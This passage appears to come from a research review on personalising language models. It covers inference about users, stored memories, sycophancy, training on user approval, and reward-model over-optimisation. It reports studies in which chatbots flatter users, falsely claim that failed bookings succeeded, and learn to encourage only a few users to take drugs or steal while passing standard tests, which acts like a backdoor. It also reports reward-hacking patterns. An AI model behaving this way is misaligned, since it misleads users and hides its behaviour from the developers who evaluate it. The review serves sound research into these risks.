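Every model over-inferred, with rates ranging from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 41.6% of claims were over-inferred, with 31.1% fabricated and 10.5% stereotyped. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for people who fit stereotypes and 37.0% for those who defied them. The task affected the rate more than the choice of model did.

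| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend away | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
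| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

(The abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, but the table's 57.8% is the figure that matches the overall total.)

The tasks encouraged some of this invention. In the first, the model was asked what it thinks the user's home looks like, and in every task it was instructed to be specific and personalised. The judge also ignored what a request implies. It counted a dating profile as fabricated when it said the user wanted to meet someone adventurous, although people who ask for a dating profile presumably want to meet someone. The rates are therefore better evidence that models fill gaps when encouraged to than that four in ten of their everyday statements about users are baseless.

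Sun and colleagues also asked each model to classify the claims in its own answers. Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher judged rates, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13.0%, and the highest judged rate. But the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and several of the 12 models come from the same developers. Without the two models with the lowest self-reported rates, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation shrinks to −0.33. Self-assessment was more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer from the worse half and one from the better half, it identified the worse one 58–83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

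MirageBench uses stated facts and contains no labelled comparisons, so its percentages don't measure how often a personalised reward model misjudges someone's taste. The pressure to fill gaps also applies to reward models, and is probably stronger there, because a choice between two replies gives even less information about the user than a sentence does. A false belief about taste is also harder to notice than a false sentence about an apartment, because it is hidden in a list of weights unless the system also describes the user in words.

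### How guesses persist

A guess in a single reply does limited harm, but one saved to the user's stored memories can come back in every session, because many systems load the whole list each time (*PersistBench*, 2026). It can also lead to further guesses. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces how a wrong response can enter memory and shape both later answers and the user's later questions.

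In a pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's file grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and the five models that added the most removed only 0.4–5% of entries per round. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot covered only two people, and the researchers instructed the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some of the growth came from the instructions.

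Real memories seem better grounded than the MirageBench results, probably because noting down what someone said leaves less room for invention than writing them a reference. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They judged that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves roughly 330 that were not. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions.

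Even a memory that was once true can mislead. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when later events undo an earlier fact. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, then asks for a commuting plan. Across 400 such cases, the best model answered 55.2% of questions correctly. Models often found the newer information but failed to act on it. If they miss changes in what users told them, they are unlikely to remove things from memory that users never said.

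### How people react to guesses about themselves

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them the results. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked half of these themselves, and the tool had marked the other half as sensitive. Their main reaction was curiosity. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate.

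Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that people found both surprising and intrusive, compared with 4.82 for those rated lowest on both. Some of the discomfort came from errors. One participant had brainstormed about acting for a course, and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Another objected that the tool had treated a single request as a habit. But 15 inferences were accurate and unwelcome, including one about gender identity and legal records, so better accuracy would not remove the problem.

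Participants wanted to see the messages behind an inference, correct it, limit who could use it, or let it expire. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using inferences to improve later conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside tools that act for the user (2.34). All of them lived in the United States, and most were young and familiar with AI, so other users may be less comfortable.

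### Acting on what the evidence supports

Sun and colleagues propose labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from a named piece of evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating anything without a link to evidence as a hypothesis. A system could then act on the items linked to evidence and show users the rest for correction. This works only for guesses that are written down. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct unwritten guesses by adjusting the model's internal activity. Pushing it towards the identity the user had stated worked well, but when the user had stated nothing, pushing it towards "no information" generally made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often.

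People seem to want a different kind of reply when a preference is in doubt. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 500 conversations and chose between replies. When the user had clearly stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the evidence was ambiguous, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and mostly preferred replies that asked, checked or offered more than one option. When eight models wrote their own replies, they mainly acted on the uncertain preference in 59% of cases.

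When shown four replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time under uncertainty, but they wrote a suitable reply only 37% of the time. When told which approach to take, they followed it in 95% of replies. None of the five prompting and sampling methods helped consistently, but training on the annotators' preferences helped with new users.

If asking would be a nuisance, the system can fall back on what suits most people, which requires no guess about the individual. Suppose a default reply is worth 1 point to everyone, while a tailored one is worth 2 points to a user who has the guessed taste and −1 to a user who doesn't. Tailoring is better on average only if the guess has more than a two-in-three chance of being right, so the system should not act on a guess that is 60% likely. The default still has the weakness of any pooled preference, which is that it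 can hide differences between users. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study with 34 participants, found that people often cared about the same broad qualities but wanted them in opposite directions.

Personalisation needs some inference, because any prediction about a pair the user hasn't seen goes beyond the labels. Even the largely generic profiles that Tang and colleagues tested were of some use. But Sun and colleagues' results don't support their stronger claim that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation. On average, 58% of claims were either grounded or a reasonable step from the evidence, and the birthday gift task, arguably the most useful of the six, had the lowest rate of over-inference.

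How much evidence an inference needs depends on what the system does with it. If the system wrongly guesses that a user likes short answers, the user can ask for more detail. But a stored guess that the user fears failure, if wrong, may affect the system's advice about jobs for months, and the user may never learn why it gives that advice.

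## What if the user's labels reward the wrong thing?

A system that treats labels as a record of the user's interests can learn a misspecified objective even if it avoids unsupported guesses, because a label records only which reply pleased the user when they read it. The user may later find out that the reply was false or led to a bad decision, or wish they had heard criticism instead.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why approval is a poor guide. People like replies that support their biases, and they often rate advice before its consequences appear. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, so someone may thank it for booking a flight before discovering that there is no ticket.

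### Why more labels can make it worse

Suppose a user's choices imply a weight of 1 on accuracy and 2 on agreement, though on reflection the user would want agreement to count for nothing. The system has already learned the accuracy weight from other people, and it starts with an agreement weight of 0. As labels arrive, its estimate of the agreement weight rises towards 2. Say the estimate after n labels is 2n/(n + 10), where the 10 reflects the strength of the starting assumption. The system must then choose between a critical, true reply and an agreeable, false one.

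| Labels | Estimated weight on agreement | Predicted chance that the user picks the false reply | Reply the system gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | True |
| 5 | 0.67 | 42% | True |
| 30 | 1.50 | 62% | False |
| 100 | 1.82 | 69% | False |

With few labels, the system's starting assumption protects the user from their own momentary taste, but once the system has more than ten, it gives the false reply. Its predictions still improve because the user would pick that reply 73% of the time, so a developer who checked only held-out choices would see steady progress.

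A different kind of label, such as a rating given a week later, might correct this, but a delay doesn't always help. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice. When a harmful choice felt good in the short term, they still gave high ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the choice's drawbacks.

### Agreement from profiles and memories

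Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. Most of the evidence linking sycophancy to personalisation comes from chatbots that receive a profile or past conversations as text, so it is only indirect evidence about models trained on a user's labels.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American college students who used GPT-4.1 Mini for everyday questions over two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a short profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided in all ten cases that the poster had. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the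 user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

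The increases in sycophancy don't seem to come from modelling the student more accurately. In the two models Jain and colleagues checked, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality. Conversations with nothing in them about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suggest may matter more than the information.

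Political mirroring worked differently. Two models proposed and explained a policy on each of ten topics, with and without the conversations, and students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Having the conversations made no significant difference on its own, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics. Compared with no inference, an inference that students rated "very accurate" went with a match about 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini. The same students rated both the inferences and the explanations, so some of the link may come from students who gave generous ratings to both.

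Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish warmth from agreement on substance. They gave nine models a persona with randomly chosen traits and no instruction about how to use it. A judge model compared each reply with one written without the persona. It rated the reply with the persona as more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs for requests for advice and 64% for moral conflicts, where 50% would mean no difference.

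Personalisation's effect on the substance of replies depended on the model's role. When the model gave personal advice, the personalised reply was more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of pairs, so personalisation made the models challenge users more. In a debate, where the model acted as a peer, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. In moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum, personas did not consistently change how the models assigned blame. Jain and colleagues found large increases in sycophancy on similar conflicts, perhaps partly because they told the models to personalise.

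A model can challenge a user without advising them well. Kelley and Riedl found that models often challenged users by attributing the problem to the user's personality. The traits were random, so these explanations had no connection to the person who originally asked the question, and the test did not measure whether the advice was better.

The study also includes 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as a user who wants to avoid injury but also wants extreme workouts. A model defended the goal for ten rounds against a copy of itself, which played the user and argued for the preference. The defender gave way more often in later rounds. Telling the defender about the user's traits made no significant difference, but it gave way significantly more often when the user's arguments drew on invented personal experience. All the users in this study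 were simulated.

### What PRISK measured

PRISK, a test by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looks for two other side effects as well as sycophancy. One is irrelevant personalisation, such as bringing a user's job or health into an arithmetic problem. The other is preference narrowing, where the model leaves out options that would have been useful to the user. The researchers tested 13 models with a user profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, with both and with neither. Higher scores are better, and these are averages over all 13 models:

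| Information about the user | Avoiding irrelevant detail | Useful options included | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Memories | 95.4% | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| Profile | 50.9% | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Both | 54.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |

Profiles did more damage than memories on every measure. The two largest falls in the last column were for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 99.8% with no information to 14.9% with a profile and memories combined, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 99.5% to 20.3%. Models also left out different options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health.

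The sycophancy scores exaggerate the harm. A judge model scored each reply by how far it had moved from a general reply towards the user's preferences, and some of that movement is the purpose of personalisation. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side. The small reward models described earlier largely ignored swapped labels, but these chatbots followed a written preference closely, even on questions that called for a neutral answer.

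Asking the models to first consider whether they needed the personal information helped mostly with the superficial problem of irrelevant detail. With a profile and memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant detail rose from 21.5% to 81.0%, while its score for useful options rose only from 22.1% to 36.3%. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose from 0.4% to 21.0%, still below the 55.1% it scored without any information about the user.

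Not all mirroring is bad. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that adapting to a user's emotional state may be welcome in a companion app, though it would be out of place in an answer about facts. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when no answer is objectively correct. Jain says in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that developers can personalise a model in many ways without making it overly agreeable.

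### Training on approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and updated it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

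In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as the original model. The chatbot learned to treat users differently because that earned the most approval, even though the developer had not fitted anything to individual users. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in models fitted separately to each user.

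Their two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips. The researchers had designed many of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show that training on approval can produce such behaviour but don't show how often real users would cause it.

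Five months later, a milder case occurred in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

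OpenAI's checks before release failed in the same way as the held-out choices in the example above. Users who tried the update liked it, and its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good user feedback. Afterwards it promised to add such tests and to hold back releases over problems with behaviour, even when user ratings were good.

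Later results for OpenAI's models are mixed. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more sycophantic when given a profile, but on PRISK, GPT-5.4's resistance to sycophancy fell from 76.2% to 10.3% when it received one. The two tests measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's models got worse between those versions.

The GPT-4o update used ratings pooled from many users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each user, which is closer to the case of one person's labels. On two synthetic datasets, these models became better at predicting their user's choices but scored up to 20% lower on tests of safety and reasoning. On human-labelled summaries of Reddit posts, their scores stayed largely stable.

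The users in one of the synthetic datasets differed only in the expertise, detail and style they preferred. None of them had asked for anything unsafe, so the loss was a side effect of the training. These users supplied far more labels than a real person would. Methods that adjust only a few weights over shared reward functions should lose less, as reweighting did in the earlier test on helpfulness and harmlessness.

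### When other people bear the cost

Labels can also accurately reflect what is good for the user and still favour something the system should not do. Suppose a landlord asks the system to draft letters to tenants and always prefers the draft that misstates the tenants' right to stay. The landlord may endorse that choice on reflection and benefit from it for years. A reward model that learns this preference is accurate about the landlord, but the letters it scores highly harm the tenants, who supplied no labels.

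Some users may also supply such labels on purpose. Williams and colleagues warn that a user could, deliberately or not, train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees that user's profile. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers, and tests on typical users would not reveal it.

Instructions in a prompt give some idea of how far a model will follow a harmful user. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) gave three open models harmful personas and scored the responses for harm and for faithfulness to the persona. It then trained the models to resist, in one case with DPO.

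| Model | Harm, no persona | Harm, with persona | Harm, with persona after DPO | Faithfulness before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.373 | 0.809 → 0.737 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.357 | 0.816 → 0.734 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.176 | 0.789 → 0.561 |

The training removed between half and three quarters of the increase in harm. Llama improved most, but it also became the least faithful to its persona, so part of the gain may have come from personalising less. Even after training, its harm score with a persona was more than three times its score without one. Harmful personas also made GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model with safety training, behave worse. Good general training therefore reduces the risk, but other limits are still needed.

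### Setting limits

Most proposals let users shape a model within limits that apply to everyone. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) sets out a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for "bounded personalization", which keeps universal safety constraints and allows legitimate differences between people. A developer who uses personalised reward models could apply this idea by adding a shared safety model that judges replies to every user by the same standard.

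Whether a shared safety model can block a harmful draft depends on how the developer combines it with the personal model. Suppose a harmful letter gets 5 points from the landlord's reward model and −3 from the safety model, while an honest letter gets 1 and 0. If the system adds the scores, the harmful letter wins by 2 to 1. Doubling the weight on safety would reverse that, but a stronger preference from the landlord could put the harmful letter ahead again. If the system instead discards every draft below a safety threshold before applying the personal scores, a discarded letter can't win however strongly the landlord prefers it. This still depends on the safety model scoring the letter correctly, and a model trained without any tenancy law may let it through.

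A developer could also filter out comparisons in which the user preferred a harmful reply. This would stop crude attempts to teach harmful behavior, but it would miss a pattern made up of harmless choices. For example, although no single preference for a kinder reply is objectionable, fifty of them can teach a system never to disagree. In two of Williams and colleagues' tasks, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully even though the filter had left only borderline conversations that it classified as harmless.

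A log of the labels would let a developer find which ones caused a harmful change and undo that change. It would also let the user see what the system had learned from. But the log would record the user's tastes and worries in detail, so it needs limits on access and a deletion date.

The case for user autonomy is that someone has to decide how a chatbot behaves, and at present that is seldom the user. Dong and colleagues object that a relatively small group of researchers and organisations sets the targets for everyone. OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, accepted that one default could not suit them all and said users should have more control "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". An adult who wants encouragement rather than criticism of their poems is entitled to it. A filter strict enough to stop every harmful request would also hinder crime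 novelists and nurses.

This argument is strongest when any harm falls on the user and they know what they are choosing. Labels are weak evidence that they know. Someone who picks the warmer of two replies has not asked for a system that hides bad news, though someone who writes "don't criticise my drafts" has come much closer to asking for one. A system could therefore follow explicit requests further than inferred preferences, and ask the user before letting an inferred preference affect accuracy or advice about health and money.

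The argument gives users no right to harm others, so limits that protect third parties should not depend on the user's consent, or on the company alone. Tolety and colleagues point out that personalisation keeps customers from switching to a competitor, which gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate agreeableness. Laws and outside testing are better suited to limiting harm to others, while companies can set defaults and users can adjust things like tone and length. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into its defaults. This could make them more representative, but a majority of people can also prefer flattery.

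## What happens when an uncertain preference model is optimised hard?

A reward model can predict a user's choices well and still be a poor guide for choosing replies, because the two tasks involve different replies. Prediction is tested on pairs like the ones the user labelled, while optimisation searches for the reply with the highest score. A reply can score highly because the user would like it or because the model overrates it, and a harder search finds more of the overrated replies. Over-optimisation means raising a learned score past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving. When a policy gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors, researchers call it reward hacking.

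### Three hypotheses and three replies

Take the earlier user whose five choices fitted weights on brevity and agreement of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) equally well. Suppose the truth is (2, 0), so the user cares only about brevity, and the system has to choose between three replies:

| Reply | Brevity, agreement | Score under (2, 0), the truth | Score under (0, 2) | Score under (1, 1) | Worst score |
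|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and flattering | 0, 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B: short and frank | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: short and agreeable | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A system that settled on (1, 1) picks A, which has a score of 3 and a true value of 0. Keeping all three hypotheses and averaging their scores gives the same result.

The five labels determine the sum of the weights, so all three hypotheses give the same score to C, which resembles the replies the user preferred. The labels provide almost no information about a reply with a lot of agreement and no brevity, so A could be worth anything from 0 to 6. A can get the highest score because no label rules out a high score for it.

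An ordinary accuracy test would hardly notice. Suppose the policy writes A 1% of the time, B and C 20% each, and otherwise a long, critical reply that scores 0 under every hypothesis. Only about 2% of random pairs would include A. But best-of-N sampling with the (1, 1) weights finds A more and more often:

| N | Chance of picking A | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
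| 8 | 8% | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.13 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.92 | 0.15 |

The learned score keeps rising, while the true value peaks early and ends up below its starting point.

Worst-case scoring gives each reply its lowest score under any hypothesis. A and B each get 0 and C gets 2, so the system picks C, which is worth 2 to this user.

This caution fails if the true criterion is not among the hypotheses. Suppose the user wants the accurate reply, and only B is accurate. C still scores exactly 2 under all three hypotheses, so the system picks C, which is worthless to the user. Because the hypotheses agree on C's score, the system can't detect the mistake by looking for disagreement among them.

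### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that real reward models disagree in much the same way as these hypotheses. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the sample of text it is trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, correctly predicted an average of 69.2% of choices between chatbot replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

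The differences appeared when the models were used to select text. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 candidates more than half the time, both for chatbot replies and for summaries of Reddit posts. Models with a different pretraining seed also scored the winning reply much lower than the model that had picked it. Models with the same pretraining seed gave it higher scores, which suggests that they shared some of that model's errors. The gap remained in larger models, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak drift penalty. The preference data had left the reward underspecified, as D'Amour and colleagues define the term.

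An ensemble, which combines several models' scores, should help if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. When the largest models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a single model's choice beat an untuned summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% if they shared a pretraining seed and 90% if their seeds differed.

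These win rates come from a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the smaller models' errors. A separate language model, not trained on that data, also rated the ensembles' choices higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot replies. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, they made up roughly 50% of replies. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and news summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers. All five reward models rewarded these changes, so combining them gave no warning. They shared the same error, as the hypotheses did in the example of the user who wanted accuracy.

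The result is a reason for caution about ensembles that use little compute, such as HyRe's 100 heads, which share one pretrained model. HyRe, however, uses them to adapt to a user rather than to prevent reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles that adjusted a network's inner layers resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads.

Worst-case scoring across an ensemble also requires scores on a common scale. Subtracting 10 from every score under (0, 2) would not change that hypothesis's predictions, but it would change the worst scores to −4 for A, −10 for B and −8 for C. The system would then pick A. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a centring penalty like the one in PerSPL.

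### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

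They measured drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64. If d is the square root of this number, the true reward under best-of-N closely followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this formula to results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

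Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would improve the true reward by less than the score suggests but would never reduce it. The fall in true reward must therefore involve another kind of error, such as scores that are badly wrong on unusual replies.

Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the peak in true reward and reduced the decline from further optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A personalised reward model can work with fewer comparisons from its user only if it first learns from other users' labels.

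Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the qualities of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons and a drift of at most K can then improve the average reply by no more than

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

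where p is the chance that any given reply would be a candidate answer to the new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this limit. With 16 labels, that happens at a drift of 3.5, or about best-of-89, if every labelled reply is a candidate for the new prompt. If only one in a hundred is, it happens at 0.28, which lies between best-of-2 and best-of-3.

These figures are unsuitable as product settings because they come from a model in which nothing is known from other users and one reply's quality gives no information about another's. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the best achievable reward did rise roughly with √(ln M) between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

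DPO and similar methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

Real users' reactions can produce the same kind of failure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions. Messages that had earned them often ended with a phrase like "bye, sending love!". The share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate optimisation and 2.8% with aggressive optimisation, and only the aggressively optimised version began to repeat it over and over. The training used reactions from many users rather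 than one person.

### A reward that is partly right

Over-optimisation is easiest to follow when the learned reward has one true part and one spurious part. An example is the earlier formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is acceptability and s is the spurious feature. The January 2026 paper treats tuning as exponential tilting, which has the same formula as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. It concludes that tuning improves quality when the reward is aligned with quality, but can amplify the error when the reward is not.

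The amplification is simple to calculate if q and s follow bell curves across the policy's possible replies. Tuning then changes the average acceptability by

[α Var(q) + (1 − α) Cov(q, s)] / β

Var(q) is the variance of q, and Cov(q, s) is positive if q and s tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose α = 0.6 and Var(q) = 1. On everyday questions, the more acceptable replies may also be more flattering. If the covariance there is 0.5, tuning with β = 1 raises acceptability by 0.8. On questions where the honest answer is unwelcome, the covariance might be −2, and the same tuning would lower acceptability by 0.2, or by 0.8 with β = 0.25. If the user labelled only everyday questions, the labels would contain no evidence of this loss.

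Even a correct preference can do damage if the system adds it to another reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), models received one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for a short answer. One model trained on the sum was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and it replied only "1", when the correct answer is 4. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, training on an evenly weighted sum favours whichever reward is easier to earn. In their experiments, lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

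Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better than adding the correctness and brevity rewards together. With four attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% for one trained on the sum. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model rewarded for correctness alone. A user who wants short answers presumably wants correct ones too, so a personalised system could apply the same rule wherever it can check correctness.

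### What is known about personalised reward models

No published study appears to have measured this rise and fall for a reward model fitted to a few labels from one person. Measuring it would require real users to judge replies chosen under increasingly strong optimisation, and the two volunteer studies described earlier each tested only one setting.

Cai and colleagues, who developed meta reward modelling, expect reward hacking to be worse in personalised systems because each user's feedback is limited and narrow. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A method that fits only a few weights may be less prone to reward hacking because it has fewer ways to go wrong than one that retrains a whole model, though it inherits any errors in the shared reward functions.

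Indirect evidence suggests that a preference model's prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform when optimised. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tested personalised reward models on three datasets and found that accuracy failed as a way to choose which model should guide a policy as it generates text. This use requires the reward model to judge unfinished replies, which accuracy tests on pairs of finished replies do not cover.

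The best-of-64 experiment by Ma, Zhang and Zhao, described earlier, comes closest to a direct measurement. As N grew from 1 to 64, the scores of replies picked by general-purpose reward models mostly stayed flat or fell. With one of these models, InternLM2, the ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.038 on titles for academic papers and 0.025 on tweets. The exception was explanations of why a product suits someone, where scores rose by up to 0.025 with two of the four reward models.

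The researchers trained a small ranking model on candidates from the same generator. Its performance improved as N increased on all nine datasets, though on four of them it levelled off between N = 16 and N = 32. Its training data resembled the text it later had to choose between, which fits the explanation that reward models fail on unfamiliar replies. The experiment tested PReF, LoRe and PAL only at N = 64, so it can't show whether they would have performed better with a smaller N.

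Fine-tuning a whole reward model on one narrow kind of data can also change its preferences on other subjects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on narrow harmful examples preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of test pairs from other subjects. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points, so a developer who checked only the benchmark could miss the change. Ordinary users' labels should have a much smaller effect, because the training data in this study were deliberately harmful.

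### Comparing the remedies

The usual defence is the drift penalty. In the example with replies A, B and C, reinforcement learning with the (1, 1) weights gives an average true value of 1.44 with a penalty strength of β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 0.5, but 0.54 with β = 0.25. The stronger penalties work only because the starting model rarely writes A, so they would suppress an equally rare but excellent reply just as much.

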